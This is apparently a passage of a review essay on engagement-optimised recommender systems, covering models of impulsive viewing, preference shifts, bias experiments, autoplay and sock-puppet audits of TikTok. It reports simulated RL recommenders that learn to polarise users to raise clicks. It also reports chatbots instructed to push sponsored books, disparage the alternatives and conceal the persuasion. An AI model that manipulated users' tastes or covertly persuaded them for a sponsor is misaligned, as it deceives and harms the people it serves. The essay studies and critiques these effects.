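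In the second phase the reflective self wants to leave but can't until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. The last item of the first phase may already have failed to appeal to it, in which case the second phase has no items. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, so the average number is p + p² + p³ + …, which equals p/(1 − p). The user loses W on each of these items and gets nothing in return.

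Adding the two phases gives the expected length of a session and its expected net utility:

Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. Greater moreishness and a higher q both lengthen the session, but moreishness lowers its value, while a higher q raises it as long as v is greater than W.

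### Two sessions of fifteen items

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9. In the first three rows of the table, the content becomes increasingly moreish. In the last row, the content has no impulsive appeal but holds the reflective self's interest for longer.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulsive appeal | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
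| More moreish still | 5/6 | 0.9 | 15 | 0 |
| Longer real interest | 0 | 14/15 | 15 | 7.5 |

A company that tries the first three kinds of content in turn sees sessions grow from 10 items to 14 and then 15, so each step looks like an improvement. Meanwhile, the user's gain falls from 5 to zero. If p rises any further, the user quits, and the average session drops from 15 items to zero with no earlier decline. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why some of a platform's heaviest users suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

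They prove that the result in the third row holds generally. When a company can vary only moreishness, the content that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. As long as the user still gains something from a visit, slightly more moreish content will lengthen it, so sessions are longest when that gain has fallen to zero.

The last two rows have the same session length, but the user gains 7.5 in one and nothing in the other, so session length alone doesn't show how much the user gains.

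Moreish content can also be better content, so the company should not necessarily remove all of it. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Utility is then highest at p = 0.5, where the user views 11 items and gains 6, compared with 5 at p = 0. But sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.9, where the user views between 18 and 19 items and gains nothing. A company that starts with dull content and makes it more moreish to lengthen sessions will therefore help its users until p reaches 0.5, then start to harm them.

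Session length can also be misleading when users don't act on impulse. Suppose a company replaces a good short tutorial with a drawn-out series, so that q rises to 0.95 and v falls to 1.2. With p at 0, sessions double to 20 items, but utility falls from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the longest sessions isn't the best for users, either it is more moreish than the best content, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. If nothing on a platform is very moreish and all its items have about the same value, engagement is a good guide to what users want.

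### How a company could tell the difference

A company could ask people how long they had meant to stay. This would distinguish the two 15-item sessions, since one user meant to view 10 items and the other meant to view 15. The company could also add a reminder to take a break, which would have little effect on someone who was still interested but would give someone staying on impulse a chance to leave. Counting visitors as well as minutes would also help, because moreish content drives some people away while lengthening the visits of those who remain.

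Surveys of satisfaction with a session are harder to interpret. For the third row of the table, the paper's formulas give an average utility of about −0.9 for sessions of 14 items and about +4 for sessions of 40, even though the average over all sessions is zero. Very long sessions are more likely to come from an unusually long spell of real interest. A company might therefore find that its longest sessions were its most satisfying and wrongly conclude that its content was harmless. It would learn more by changing the feed and checking whether satisfaction and session length move in the same direction.

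In the model, autoplay raises p because it gives the reflective self fewer chances to take over. This does little damage if the content isn't moreish. A larger menu of suggested videos gives the reflective self a better best option, but each extra thumbnail is another chance to catch the impulsive self. If each thumbnail has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, a menu of ten has a 65 per cent chance. In the paper's calculations, the menu that maximises engagement is usually larger than the one that is best for the user, although the paper also constructs a case in which it is smaller.

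### What the result depends on

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that items are drawn independently from the same pool and that the feed doesn't adapt during a session, though real feeds do. They also assume that the user never changes, so in their model, viewing a hundred items today doesn't make someone more likely to be hooked tomorrow. This is why they distinguish moreishness from addiction.

A stronger assumption is that the reflective self correctly estimates what a visit will be worth. This keeps utility in the model from falling below zero, so a feed can leave people worse off than a different feed would, but never worse off than staying away. Suppose instead that a user expects p to be 0.8 when it is really 0.9. The user expects to gain 1 from each visit but loses 4, and keeps coming back. Utility can also fall below zero if people arrive without deciding to, for example because a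 friend has sent them a video.

The model treats the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants. That is reasonable for someone who regrets staying up until 2 a.m., but less so for a tired parent who enjoys an evening of skateboarding videos while feeling that she ought to be reading a serious novel. An economist who gave some weight to the impulsive self's enjoyment would find less harm in the same session.

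The assumption that the company means well makes the result more worrying, because it means that greed isn't necessary for the harm.

*Ranking for engagement*, published by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio in February 2026, models harm to public debate. A click adds 1 to a news item's popularity, while a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η, and more popular items rank higher. People like and share only items close to their own views, and people with extreme views do so more often. A larger η therefore raises engagement, but it also moves clicks towards extreme items, which increases misinformation and polarisation. The paper proposes taxing likes and shares, so that a profit-seeking company would choose a smaller η.

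The result on misinformation depends on the assumption that the truth lies in the middle of the range of opinion. Misinformation in the model is the distance between the truth and the items people click on, so extreme items count as misinformation by definition. The result wouldn't apply to a question on which an unpopular minority is right.

### Learning tastes and learning weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, separate two things that a recommender could learn about a person. In their simulation, a system chooses one video a day from 1,000 candidates. Each video has five scores for features that people value, such as genre and storyline, and five for tricks, such as cliffhangers and lists. Each user has five matching scores for preferences and five for susceptibility to the tricks. The probability that the user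 watches the whole video is

exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video's scores and the user's on the preference features, and Δ_p is the same distance on the tricks.

The researchers averaged the results over 150 simulated users. A system that had the users' preference and irrationality scores from the start got them to finish about 77 per cent of its videos. A system that began with neither started below 40 per cent and improved as it learned. Systems that began with only the preferences or only the irrationalities did equally well, with results between those two. A system that always picked the video closest to the user's preferences got users to finish only about 46 per cent.

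Information about weaknesses was as useful as information about tastes because of how the formula is built. Swapping Δ_R and Δ_p leaves the probability unchanged, and each distance covers five features scored between 0 and 1. Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge this symmetry. We therefore can't infer from the tie how much a real feed gains from either kind of knowledge.

Gorman and Armstrong set the user's reward for watching a video at 10 − 100Δ_R², and at zero for doing something else. The 77 per cent system gave users about −2.4, and the 46 per cent system gave them about +3. The system that began with knowledge of users' preferences did the least harm at first, but its videos got worse for users as it learned their irrationalities. The one that began with knowledge of their irrationalities improved as it learned their preferences. The sign of the −2.4 depends on the constant 10, and a somewhat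 larger constant would make it a gain. The gap between the two systems is more meaningful, because it arises whenever the video a person is most likely to finish isn't the one that suits them best.

They also argue that no amount of behavioural data can separate preferences from irrationalities without further assumptions. People's behaviour depends on both what they want and how they fall short of it, and many combinations of the two would produce the same behaviour. The two 15-item sessions are a small example. Someone has to supply what Gorman and Armstrong call normative assumptions, such as that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is angry, and that this is bad.

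### Splitting a gain in clicks

The same problem arises when a new algorithm gets more clicks than the old one. *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhengbang Zhu et al., 2024) points out that the new algorithm may understand people's preferences better, or it may be better at using their limited rationality to get them to consume too much. The paper proposes a four-stage test in which researchers calculate users' initial preferences, collect training data, train the algorithm and let it interact with users, and then compute two measures, the Manipulation Score and Preference Shift.

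Zhu and his co-authors tried this on several standard algorithms with synthetic and real-world datasets. In some cases, an algorithm achieved a high click-through rate by prompting users to choose more items they hadn't favoured at first, rather than by learning their initial preferences better. The results depended noticeably on the training data, especially for the more powerful algorithms. They recommend that designers maximise performance subject to a limit on manipulation.

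The difficulty is that the test compares people's choices with their initial preferences. If a music service gets someone who has never chosen jazz to try it, and she loves it, she has also picked something she didn't initially favour. Carroll and colleagues, whose 2023 paper proposed the four axes of manipulation, object to treating every significant change in preference as manipulation. The test can show that a rise in clicks came with choices outside people's earlier tastes, but someone still has to decide whether people were seduced or discovered something they like.

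### Why a long horizon rewards changing people

Users' tastes stay fixed in both the two-selves model and Gorman and Armstrong's model. In reality, what a recommender shows people may change what they like or want. This change, called a preference shift, gives the recommender another way to increase engagement.

A myopic system chooses whatever has the best expected response now. A system trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error to maximise a total reward) can also account for how today's choice affects later responses. Designers set how much later rewards count with a discount factor between 0 and 1, where 0 makes the system myopic.

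A system that maximises total reward has an incentive to change people's tastes, because what people see affects what they like, and some tastes are easier to serve than others. There may be more content for those tastes, or people who hold them strongly may click more or be easier to predict. Moving a person towards such a taste therefore raises later rewards, and with enough data the system can find the recommendations that do this. This can happen even if its designers reward only clicks and never mention preferences.

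Suppose a left-leaning reader clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing posts and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. A myopic system will always show her left-wing posts. But suppose one infuriating right-wing post would raise her click rate on left-wing posts to 44 per cent. Showing it loses 0.3 of a click now and gains 0.04 of a click on each later post, so the gains exceed the loss after eight more posts. If 29 posts remain, the total rises by 0.86 clicks, but if only five remain, it falls by 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later gains could never add up to more than 0.04 of a click, so the system would not show the right-wing post.

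### Profiling, polarising and satisfying

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this kind of strategy "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. In their causal influence diagram, one path runs from a recommendation to the user's hidden interests, and from there to later clicks and reward. The diagram needs to include hidden interests because people can behave identically for different reasons. In their example, Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The system has the same record for both, but an article on national politics will probably do better with Alice.

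They distinguish between tampering that a system could learn and tampering that it does learn. Tampering is learnable if the system can affect people's interests and would earn more reward by doing so. The system has learned to tamper only if at least some of its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's later interests. The causal diagram can show at most that tampering is learnable.

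To test the second, they simulated a system that makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They modelled five kinds of user. The "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other sources. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a limit of 75 per cent. The researchers took this effect from studies of polarisation on social media. The system had data only on how many posts it had shown from each source and how many of those the user had clicked. It used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each situation.

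With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, although these got few clicks. In the second half it showed left-wing posts, which the user was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no such way to influence centrists, and its recommendations to them stayed close to their initial preferences. The same phases appeared with users whose click rates had not appeared in training.

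Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with the source that had done best. It earned a similar total reward, yet the Q-learning system arrived at the polarising strategy every time they retrained it. They see this as a further reason for concern, because training produced a harmful strategy even though a fairly harmless one was nearly as good. But the result also suggests that a company in this simulated world could stop tampering without losing much reward.

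Fixing the problem is difficult even in theory. A designer could model a person's preferences at the start and reward the system only for engagement that the model predicts. This would remove the incentive to change the person. But if she later became interested in politics for reasons of her own, the system would keep treating her as uninterested.

### Measuring a preference shift

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to measure such changes by simulating users whose tastes are directions on a circle. Users start near 130 degrees and tend to drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy. They choose more predictably near two other points on the circle, which makes them easier to engage there. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning moved users far from their starting point and gathered them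 in one region. A myopic recommender moved them the same way, but much less.

The researchers scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: those the users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed. The third set is meant to approximate natural change.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by random-feed tastes |
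|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning did best on users' current tastes, which are what an engagement metric measures. By their earlier tastes, however, the items they were now choosing had no value. For the last two rows, Carroll and colleagues changed the training to reward the system for items that also suited the other two sets of tastes. They describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but reinforcement learning lost about 30 per cent, while the myopic system gained engagement.

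The researchers admit that neither initial tastes nor a random feed is a neutral baseline, so they propose using the scores only to flag systems for closer inspection.

A real company can't observe users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from records of what the system had offered and what users had chosen. The model correctly ranked the penalised reinforcement-learning system above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the unpenalised system's total score as 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33. The method also requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices that nobody can check against real tastes.

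### Different psychology, different strategy

The strategy a simulated system learns depends on how its designers assume people change. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, argue that models of these changes should start from effects that psychologists have measured. They criticise the 2022 preference-shift study for adopting an economic theory of how people choose their preferences without discussing whether it applies to recommender systems.

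The models include three effects on people's tastes. With mere exposure, each viewing closes a fixed share of the remaining gap between a person's taste and the item. If that share is 10 per cent, about half the original gap is gone after seven viewings. With operant conditioning, tastes move towards items that turn out better than expected and away from disappointing ones. With hedonic adaptation, tastes drift back to a baseline regardless of what the feed shows.

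The effects in experiments are often modest and depend on the setting. In one study of product pictures, each extra exposure raised ratings by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In another, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute into the song.

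In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, showing right-wing posts to a left-leaning reader pushed her further left. If mere exposure were the stronger effect, the same posts would make her like right-wing content more, and the three-phase strategy would fail. A long-horizon system would still have an incentive to change her, but it would have to do so differently. The incentive to change users is therefore a more general result than the three-phase strategy.

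Curmei and colleagues also show that standard checks can miss this kind of influence. They simulated a recommender that detected which way a user's tastes had just moved and recommended only items further in that direction. With mere exposure, it produced higher engagement and more varied consumption than a standard recommender. A company tracking those two measures would have considered it an improvement, although the variety came from continually shifting users' tastes. The researchers haven't tested their models on data from a deployed system.

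### From simulated users to deployed feeds

These simulations show that a learning system can find a manipulative strategy if one exists and increases its reward, but not that one exists for real people, because the programmers decided how the simulated users would respond. Carroll and colleagues say they chose their set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on the incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that their simulation reveals little about how tampering would look in practice. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) followed up their work by training systems with rewards designed to encourage manipulating users' political beliefs. He states that his thesis isn't meant to prove that such manipulation is happening, or even that it is possible with current methods.

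Some companies use reinforcement learning in recommendation. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube, Meta and others that improved performance in real use. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that Facebook has begun to integrate such systems, citing papers on a general software platform called Horizon and on controlling how often the company delivers its products to users. This evidence does not show that Facebook chooses posts for its main feed based on their effect on people's future tastes.

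X's published ranking formula is myopic, since it adds up predicted reactions to a single post. But a company can introduce a long-horizon incentive through how it chooses the formula's weights. If it tests several sets of weights for months and keeps the one that brings people back most often, it may select weights that change people in profitable ways, even though the ranking model predicts only the next reaction. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied a similar process, in which a training method that keeps the more successful of many competing systems can favour those that change their users. Published ranking code is therefore not enough to rule out a long-horizon incentive.

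Direct tests on real recommenders are scarce. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) attempts one with data about Amazon's book recommendations. It tests whether Barrier-to-Exit, a measure meant to capture how hard a recommender makes it for people to change their preferences, has grown over the years. The data are only a biased part of what Amazon's system uses, so the results may not hold for its customers in general. Readers' tastes may also become more settled for reasons unrelated to the recommender, and isolating the recommender's effect would require a comparison with similar readers who had a different one.

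## Laboratory and interface experiments on biased choice

An experiment can show how the same readers would have behaved with a different recommender, which sales records can't. Researchers randomly assign similar people to different screens, so any lasting difference in what the groups rate, choose or watch comes from the screens. Most experiments on recommender systems and cognitive biases change one feature at a time, such as a displayed rating or an autoplay setting, and measure how far a bias can move people's choices. But the researchers pick the feature, so the results don't show whether a deployed feed has learned to use it.

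### A predicted rating as an anchor

Some recommender systems tell people how much they will probably like something. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on whether such a prediction acts as an anchor, pulling a person's own rating towards it. Adomavicius and colleagues' earlier paper in Felfernig, Chen and Mandl's *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (2011) gives the detailed figures.

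In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of 5. Most of them also saw an invented prediction of their rating, either 1.5 or 4.5. Among those who saw it before the episode, the low prediction led to an average rating of 2.78 and the high one to 3.48, compared with 3.22 in a group that saw no prediction. Predictions three points apart moved ratings by only 0.7 of a point, but that is 0.71 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium to large effect.

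The prediction had about the same effect whether people saw it before or after the episode. A prediction shown afterward can't have changed how much they enjoyed watching, so Adomavicius and colleagues think the anchor works when people decide on a rating. If so, the experiment is good evidence that a displayed prediction distorts what people report, but weak evidence that it changes what they like.

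Two other groups read that the system was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. In these groups, the gap between high and low was smaller, at 0.25 points, and no longer statistically significant. The workshop paper reports this remaining effect as 0.16 standard deviations, but its averages imply about 0.27. The warning may not have caused the reduction, because the two gaps differ by 0.45 points with a standard error of about 0.35, which could be due to chance.

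The second experiment used a real recommender and 197 new participants, who watched shows it picked for them. The researchers showed some people its predicted rating unchanged and raised or lowered it by 1.5 points for others. People who saw a raised prediction rated the show 0.40 points above the true prediction on average, while those who saw a lowered one rated it 0.12 points below. Showing an accurate prediction made no difference compared with showing none.

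In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes and were shown predicted ratings that the researchers had altered by up to 1.5 points in either direction. Each point of alteration moved ratings by about 0.35 points on average. But the correlation between the alteration and the rating varied widely from person to person, from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few people's ratings tended to move in the opposite direction to the alteration.

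Anchoring affects the recommender as well as the user, because ratings are explicit signals that go back into its training data. A system that displays an inflated prediction will receive inflated ratings and look more accurate than it is. According to *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014), correcting the ratings afterwards works poorly, most likely because the anchor's effect varies so much between people and items. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, found that graphical displays of a prediction cause less bias than numbers, though no design removed it completely.

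Much, but not all, of this evidence comes from one research group. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a paper on how well people forecast their own ratings, treats the effect as established and also cites a 2003 experiment by Cosley and colleagues. Short-video feeds don't display predicted ratings, so this kind of anchoring matters more for shops and film services.

### Songs that other people downloaded

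The best-known experiment on social proof is Music Lab, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

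Every world started with no downloads, and the software assigned visitors to worlds at random, so without social influence each song should have done about equally well in all of them. Showing the download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so, and different songs won in different worlds. One song ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts, but first in one world and 40th in another. The effect was stronger when the site also sorted songs by downloads, which gave popular songs the advantage of a high position as well as a high count.

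Quality still mattered, as the songs that did best without social information rarely did badly with it, and the worst rarely did well. Most of the unpredictability was among the songs in between, where a few early downloads could lead to many more.

Salganik and Watts later tested the effect of false counts by reversing them, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. Many songs kept some of their false popularity, but the best ones gradually recovered, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall. A platform that falsifies popularity counts may therefore lose engagement, at least if it promotes songs that people don't enjoy. In the original experiment, true counts were enough to turn early luck into lasting success.

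### Position and decoys

The top items in a normal ranking are usually the ones that suit the person best, so it is hard to tell how much their position makes people choose them. One solution is to move random items to the top. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, as part of a larger experiment in which American e-book readers each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. About 400 of them used an ordinary search page. On each page of ten results, the software placed two randomly picked books first.

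People chose one of these books 22.4 per cent of the time, which is not significantly different from the roughly 20 per cent expected if position made no difference. Another group of about 400 used a chatbot that showed five books at a time in a row, with a randomly selected one in front. They chose that book 26.8 per cent of the time, a small but statistically significant advantage.

Other research has found that position matters. Schedl and colleagues cite a study in which readers voted more often for the science stories at the beginning and end of a list, especially the beginning. Choosing a book to own may take more thought than voting for a story. The search experiment also couldn't measure the advantage of being on the first page, because every page had two promoted books. In a feed, people may leave before reaching the lower items, which gives the top ones an advantage even if viewers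 have no bias.

A decoy is an option that makes a similar but better option look more attractive. Suppose a saver can choose an account that pays 4.4 per cent and locks the money up for six months, or one that pays 4.8 per cent and locks it up for a year. A third account that pays 4.3 per cent and also locks the money up for six months is worse than the first. It gives the saver no reason to prefer the first account to the second, but seeing it may still make the saver more likely to choose the first.

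In a workshop paper, Teppan and Felfernig tested these accounts along with one that paid 4.0 per cent with no lock-up. Students at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria completed 535 online sessions in which they imagined investing 5,000 euros. The decoy raised the share of students who chose the six-month account by 12.1 percentage points. Similar decoys for the other two accounts raised their shares by only 1.5 and 6.8 points, increases that could be due to chance.

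The results were weaker with real savings products from an Austrian consumer website. In this experiment, 247 students chose between a two-year and a four-year account, and most of them also saw one of four decoys. Only one decoy raised the share of students choosing the account it was meant to favour, from 34 to 48 per cent. With about 50 students in each group, that difference could be due to chance. So many students chose the other three decoys that the accounts those decoys were meant to favour were chosen less often.

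Teppan and Felfernig nevertheless consider three of their four predictions confirmed, because they also compared the two main accounts after excluding everyone who had chosen a decoy. This removed a third of the students in one group. A safer conclusion is that decoys sometimes work and that their effect on real products can be small. Decoys also require people to compare options side by side, as they can in a web shop but not in a feed that shows one video at a time.

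### Switching off autoplay

Netflix's autoplay setting, which is on by default, starts the next episode five seconds after one ends unless the viewer stops it. For *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), researchers recruited 76 regular Netflix users in the United States and had a randomly selected half switch autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. A browser extension checked the setting, and participants obtained their viewing records from Netflix.

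Before the study, participants watched about 50 minutes a day, in sessions of about 56 minutes. The researchers compared how each group's viewing changed from the previous six months. Relative to the control group, people without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day, and their sessions were nearly 18 minutes shorter. They also took 24 seconds longer between episodes, but the time between sessions didn't clearly change.

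These effects are large, but the 21 minutes reflects a smaller increase in daily viewing, not a decrease. Daily viewing rose in both groups during the study, possibly because taking part made people think about Netflix, and it rose less without autoplay. The result for session length is easier to interpret, since sessions stayed about the same length in the control group and became shorter in the group without autoplay. To judge whether chance could explain the differences, the researchers compared each group's averages with those from 164 earlier periods of the same length. These periods overlap heavily, because only about 16 separate 11-day periods fit into six months, so the baseline contains less information than 164 separate periods would.

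Some of the reduction in recorded viewing may be time when nobody was watching. Netflix records what was playing but not whether anyone was watching, and several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep. With autoplay on, episodes keep playing after the viewer falls asleep, so turning it off would shorten the recorded session without changing any decision.

UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix's autoplay* says that the longer gaps allowed people to reflect on what they were watching. Some participants described this, including one who began to notice when they had started a third episode. Another disliked having to get out of bed to find the remote. Reflection and inconvenience would both shorten sessions, but only reflection suggests that people were watching more than they wanted to. The viewing records can't distinguish the two because they don't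 show how long anyone had meant to watch.

Before the study, 95 per cent of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix, yet 62 per cent were reluctant to have content play automatically. Afterwards, about half of those who had switched autoplay off planned to turn it back on, and about a third planned to leave it off. One person who wanted it back said, "I like putting things back like they were". A preference for the familiar may itself be a default effect, so their plan to restore autoplay isn't clear proof that people are better off with it.

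The researchers recommend further studies on whether the effect lasts. Their results apply more to series than to short videos, because series made up 86 per cent of viewing time and autoplay usually continued one the viewer had already chosen. On TikTok, people swipe to reach the next video, so the default works differently.

### Using biases on purpose

In all these experiments, the researchers built or changed a screen to test a bias they had already chosen. Autoplay comes closest to something software could learn to exploit by itself, because it is a real feature that affects viewing time. But people at Netflix, not a ranking model, added it in 2016.

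In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020), Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues described work at Adobe's research arm. They argued that the next generation of recommenders should model each person's biases, including loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. They wanted such systems to be "win-win" for marketers and consumers, and wrote that the technology did not yet exist in industry.

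Theocharous and colleagues give the example of a woman who invests only in shares she already knows. A recommender could make a more diversified portfolio seem familiar by mentioning friends who hold something similar. This might help her, because diversification reduces risk. But a recommender could present an overpriced fund in the same way, and they don't explain how the system would distinguish the two cases. In their general framework, the system earns a reward of 1 when a user accepts a recommendation and 0 otherwise, which measures the marketer's success more directly than the consumer's. They also write that future algorithms "will be able to exploit human deviations from perfect rationality", which sounds less like something that benefits both marketers and consumers.

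Schedl and colleagues also argue that some biases can be useful if recommenders account for them, and offer three small studies as first evidence that biases appear in recommendation. One study, using 272 job advertisements and 336 applicants, tests whether a job recommender gives too much weight to what an advertisement contains and too little to what it leaves out. Removing adjectives from the advertisements caused the recommender to miss a larger number of suitable applicants. The researchers then took pairs of advertisements and applicants that it had wrongly rejected, and replaced the adjectives with ones from more successful advertisements. The score improved in 52 per cent of cases, and 12.9 per cent became matches. But one would expect about half the scores to improve if a replacement were as likely to lower a score as to raise it. The study also measures the software's sensitivity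 to wording, not a bias in any person.

Another study looks for the Ikea effect, the tendency to value something more because one helped make it. Of 88 American music listeners who made and played playlists, 48 said they played their own more often than other people's, and 18 said the opposite. This fits the Ikea effect, but it could also be because people put songs they already like on their playlists.

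The largest study used the listening records of 11,776 people and found that they preferred music from their own country. Finnish artists made up 2.3 per cent of the songs but 17 per cent of what Finnish users played. In a simulation, a standard recommender gave Swedish users less Swedish music than they actually listened to, and Brazilian users slightly more Brazilian music. A recommender that accounted for the preference could correct this. But it is debatable whether liking songs in one's own language is a cognitive bias, and correcting the recommender would only mean modelling people's tastes more accurately.

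None of these studies randomly varied what people saw or measured whether anyone benefited. It is plausible that biases can serve users, since a default can help someone stop watching as easily as it can keep them watching. To test this, researchers would need to compare a bias-aware recommender with an ordinary one and measure something other than how often people accept suggestions.

### Sponsored books in conversation

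The experiment by Salvi and colleagues goes furthest in comparing open influence with hidden influence. Each of its 2,012 participants chose a book to receive. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so on average they were no better or worse than the others. Two groups saw the sponsored books first, with no other promotion. Three other groups talked to a chatbot that was instructed to promote those books. One of these groups got no warning, while another was warned that the chatbot would promote some books and saw "Sponsored" labels on them. In the third, the chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing.

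After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and is zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Participants could then keep their book or take one dollar instead. Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let participants choose again.

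| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot persuades, no warning | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chatbot persuades, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

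Persuasion in conversation had a far larger effect than position. The chatbots, which ran on five leading language models, praised the sponsored books and tailored their arguments to the reader. They also warned about the other books or described them flatly. Conversations with more of this disparagement were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, but the researchers didn't vary the techniques separately, so they can't say whether the disparagement caused those choices.

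The labels and the warning reduced sponsored choices by only 5.7 points, which is not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a reduction of about 12 points. The comparison is slightly weaker than a single randomised experiment because the researchers tested the open and hidden versions in February 2026 and the version without a warning in January.

Salvi and colleagues think the chatbots created genuine conviction, because people in the persuasion groups were as likely to keep their book as anyone else. But only 30 to 39 per cent of participants in each condition kept it, so most preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. One would also expect similar rates if the chatbots had moved people between equally good books. After disclosure, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly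 one in seven of those who had kept it.

These results show that how well an influence is hidden is a poor guide to its strength, which is a problem for Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation has to be hidden. The chatbot that hid its persuasion influenced fewer people than the one that announced it, mainly because it used its strongest techniques less. In the search condition, hardly anyone noticed the promotion, and it had almost no effect.

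Defenders of the hiddenness account can reply that the labelled persuasion was still partly hidden. A label shows which book has a sponsor, but not that the chatbot is describing the alternatives less favourably, and most people in the labelled group failed to identify the promoted books. People in this group were also as likely as the others to change their minds after the full explanation, which suggests that they learned something from it that they hadn't learned from the labels. This fits Susser and colleagues' own point that a simple notice is not enough.

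The reply saves the definition but makes hidden influence harder to eliminate, because a company could label every sponsored item truthfully and still leave most customers unaware of how its software was influencing them. Klenk's account avoids this difficulty. On his view, the chatbot was manipulating people with or without the labels, because it promoted books that the software had picked at random, whether or not they suited the reader.

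## How quickly a feed adapts: tests with automated accounts

To measure how quickly a feed adapts, researchers use sock-puppet accounts, which imitate users and are usually run by software. The researchers control what each account does and record what the platform shows it. For example, an account might pose as a 13-year-old who watches every sad video twice and swipes past everything else.

### How a sock-puppet test works

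The accounts have to start without a history, which takes care because a platform can recognise a device or internet address. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied TikTok's For You page with simulated Android phones. Before creating accounts, their software reset each phone's advertising identifier and cleared the app's data. When TikTok asked the new user to choose interests, the software pressed "Skip".

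Each account then needs one rule for recognising videos on its topic and another for reacting to them. Early bots looked for hashtags. Many newer ones use a language model to classify each video as on or off topic from its description and hashtags. Kaplan and colleagues found that the model's classifications matched the majority view of four people for 94 to 96 per cent of videos. But the model missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the study probably understates how much cooking content its accounts saw.

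The software records every video the account is shown. The researchers also run a control account that skips every video, because a popular topic will turn up in anybody's feed.

The main advantage of using automated accounts is that researchers know everything each account has done. If Ana's feed fills with weight-loss clips, the cause may be her pauses, a search she has forgotten, or a video a friend sent her. With a bot that only pauses, researchers can rule out the other explanations.

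The main weakness of these tests is that a rule, rather than a person, decides what to watch. People tire of topics and watch some videos for personal reasons, so a bot's consistency probably makes it easier to profile. But people also comment, share and save videos, and their phones may send TikTok information that a bot's doesn't, so they could be easier to profile in other ways. The speed at which a feed adapts to a bot is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how fast it adapts to people.

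### Why the number of videos matters

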